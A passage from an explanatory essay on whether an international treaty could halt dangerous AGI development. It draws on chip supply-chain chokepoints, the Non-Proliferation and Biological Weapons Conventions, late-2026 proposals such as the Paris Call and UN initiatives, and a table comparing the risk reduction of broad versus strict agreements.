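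An agreement could also concentrate power, because it would give governments new authority to monitor chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues think the present course is worse in this respect, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

### Would a ban take a world war's worth of effort?

In the 2021 exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that banning AI would be about as easy as banning chemical weapons. People found chemical weapons horrible, and nobody was making large profits from the equipment. But AI chips earn a lot of money in many countries, including American allies. A ban would have to close those countries' chip factories and data centres and stop anyone from building more.

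He compared this to banning modern metalworking so that no other country could overtake the US and China in making aircraft. Allies would be especially unwilling to sign if the treaty let those two countries continue. He therefore thought a ban would need an effort on the scale of a world war, with credible threats of force against former allies.

Carl Shulman agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons, which had little military value. But he pointed out that metalworking is cheap and exists everywhere, while a single supply chain makes the world's most advanced chips. A few governments can control who gets those chips if AGI needs large numbers of them, but not if it needs very few.

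Yudkowsky partly changed his mind, accepting that ASML's monopoly might allow a lock on AI chips with the level of cooperation seen in the First World War rather than the Second. He still worried about how long the lock would last, because other countries might build a rival to ASML, perhaps using slightly older technology. Firing missiles at their factories would mean threatening allies again.

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and much of the knowledge needed to build one has never been written down. Shulman thought that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the rest of the world would take between two and ten years to rebuild the industry, and Yudkowsky found this reasonable. On that estimate, controlling the supply chain could gain years for safety research, but probably not the decades that Scher and colleagues want to allow for.

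### The chip supply chain in 2026

The AI chip supply chain still has very few suppliers, although TSMC now makes some advanced AI chips in Arizona. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments could monitor production fairly easily, starting with the EUV machines, the processor factories and the makers of fast memory.

China is trying to build a complete chip supply chain of its own. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced processors with an older kind of printing machine, which is slower and wastes more chips at this level of detail. Huawei designs AI chips to replace Nvidia's. By the end of 2025, a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype EUV machine that could produce the right light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

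The Netherlands has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019, so if China succeeds between 2028 and 2030, it will have needed roughly ten years. This would fit Shulman's estimate, although he was imagining the rest of the world working together rather than one country working against export controls. In late 2026 Chinese developers still depended on foreign chips, which is why Moonshot worried about losing its overseas computing power.

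China's progress in chipmaking is a bigger problem for an American attempt to control AI alone than for a treaty that China helps to lead. Once China can make its own advanced chips, the US can no longer slow it by withholding them. If both countries belonged to a treaty, however, inspectors could monitor Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, and other states would still have no other source of advanced chips. The danger would be greater if, before any agreement, China completed its own chip supply chain and sold chips freely to countries that later refused to join.

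### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed only 43 ratifications to take effect, from the US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, which is almost every state. France and China already had nuclear weapons but didn't join until 1992, so the treaty operated for 22 years without two of the five nuclear powers it recognised.

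The treaty is openly unequal. Five states can keep their nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five have promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA monitors more than 700 sites through visits and over 1,400 cameras.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. American promises to defend allies probably prevented some others from building a bomb, so the low number isn't due only to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the nine, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. North Korea signed it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

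Four holdouts are a disappointing but tolerable result for nuclear weapons, but even one might be too many if it built an AGI it couldn't control. A member could also build up its skills and equipment under a treaty and then leave, as North Korea did. To guard against this, Scher and colleagues suggest that chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or that a country's main data centres could be located abroad, where others could seize them if it withdrew.

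### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how little wide membership achieves without inspections. It took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons and now has nearly as many parties as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, which the US rejected in 2001.

The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three founding sponsors, secretly expanded its own programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. Shulman noted in 2021 that it was the largest such programme in history, and that the US couldn't be sure it existed.

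Training a frontier model, like making nuclear fuel, takes large sites, a lot of electricity and equipment that few companies make, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching it. Research into better training methods is more like growing bacteria, because a few people can do it in an ordinary building and much of it looks like permitted work. An AGI treaty's limits on training would therefore probably be easier to enforce than its ban on research. Inspectors would need to check the states that founded the treaty at least as thoroughly as any others.

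### Proposals in late 2026

None of the international initiatives of late 2026 comes close to the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. President Macron's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published on 9 November, comes from a small group of willing countries and companies. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all those risks alone.

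Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six states that signed a declaration on AI safety: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as did four civil society groups. Others can still join.

The states that signed the Paris Call include the Netherlands, a crucial supplier, but neither of the states closest to AGI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed although the American government didn't, which gives the call some reach into the US. Google didn't sign, so the call covers only part of the American frontier. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised ways to shut models down, but that the French safety group CeSIA complained the text was too weak. The text sets no deadlines and no common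 limit on risk.

The UN is trying to include every country. On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. The UN already has a forum on AI where every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

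The Barbados summit also showed what many countries would want in return for joining. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. This would spread chips to more places, but inspectors could monitor a few regional pools more easily than scattered national ones. The offer could help persuade countries to join an AGI treaty, as the offer of peaceful nuclear technology did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

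The Security Council could, in theory, bind every country without asking each to sign an agreement. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. A resolution against large training runs would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the US, China, Russia, France or Britain. In September 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that the US rejected any central international control of AI. The US has since opened a dialogue on AI with China but hasn't proposed such a resolution.

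In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. It would coordinate countries' rules and technical standards and help developing countries use AI. The proposal contained no limits on training. The organisation might attract countries that distrust a Western-led group, which would help if the US and China later agreed on limits and wanted others to accept them. But the US is unlikely to join an organisation it sees as a vehicle for Chinese influence.

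### What middle powers could do without the US or China

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could make a stronger threat than the signatories of the Paris Call. If they refused to supply any country that didn't accept limits on AGI, neither American nor Chinese companies could expand as planned.

Such a boycott would be hard to carry out. The US makes essential parts of ASML's machines, so it could stop ASML's sales in return, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American military support. Even a successful boycott would work slowly, because AI chips last for several years and the US already has most of the world's supply. China has far fewer chips, so it would feel the effects sooner, and it might see the boycott as one more American export control.

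Middle powers can more realistically prepare for a time when the US and China want an agreement. They can develop tests, train inspectors and work out treaty terms, as Britain has begun to do by testing models. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would have to act quickly once leaders became alarmed, so having an inspection method already agreed could save months. Their plan starts with declarations, communication channels and voluntary exchanges of information between the US and China, with binding limits added only later. The dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 would fit its early stages.

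### Breadth or strength?

If governments have to choose, strict limits on the US and China improve safety more than weak promises from everyone. Suppose that a dangerous AGI project could start in the US, China or any of 20 other countries. Without an agreement, the chance of one starting each year is 10% in the US, 10% in China and 1% in each of the others. The table shows how different agreements might change the risk, assuming that the countries act independently.

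| Agreement | Chance for the US and China, each | Chance for each host | Chance that at least one project starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 34% |
| All 22 sign, no inspections | 9% | 0.9% | 31% |
| US and China only, with inspections | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| US and China with inspections, plus chip controls on hosts | 1% | 0.2% | 6% |
| All 22 sign, with inspections | 1% | 0.1% | 4% |

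An agreement without inspections barely reduces the risk. Inspecting the US and China reduces it much more, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the hosts. Adding the chip suppliers removes most of that remaining risk, even though no host has signed. These percentages are guesses, but their order would stay the same as long as the US and China were much more likely than any host to start a project and chips remained hard to get.

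Wider membership becomes more valuable the longer a halt has to last. Over ten years, the chance of at least one dangerous project is 45% with chip controls on the hosts and 33% if the hosts accept inspections too. Chip controls would also weaken if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing power, because a host could do more each year with the chips it already had. A halt of a year or two might therefore work with only the US, China and the main suppliers, while one lasting decades would need inspectors in almost every country with a large data centre.
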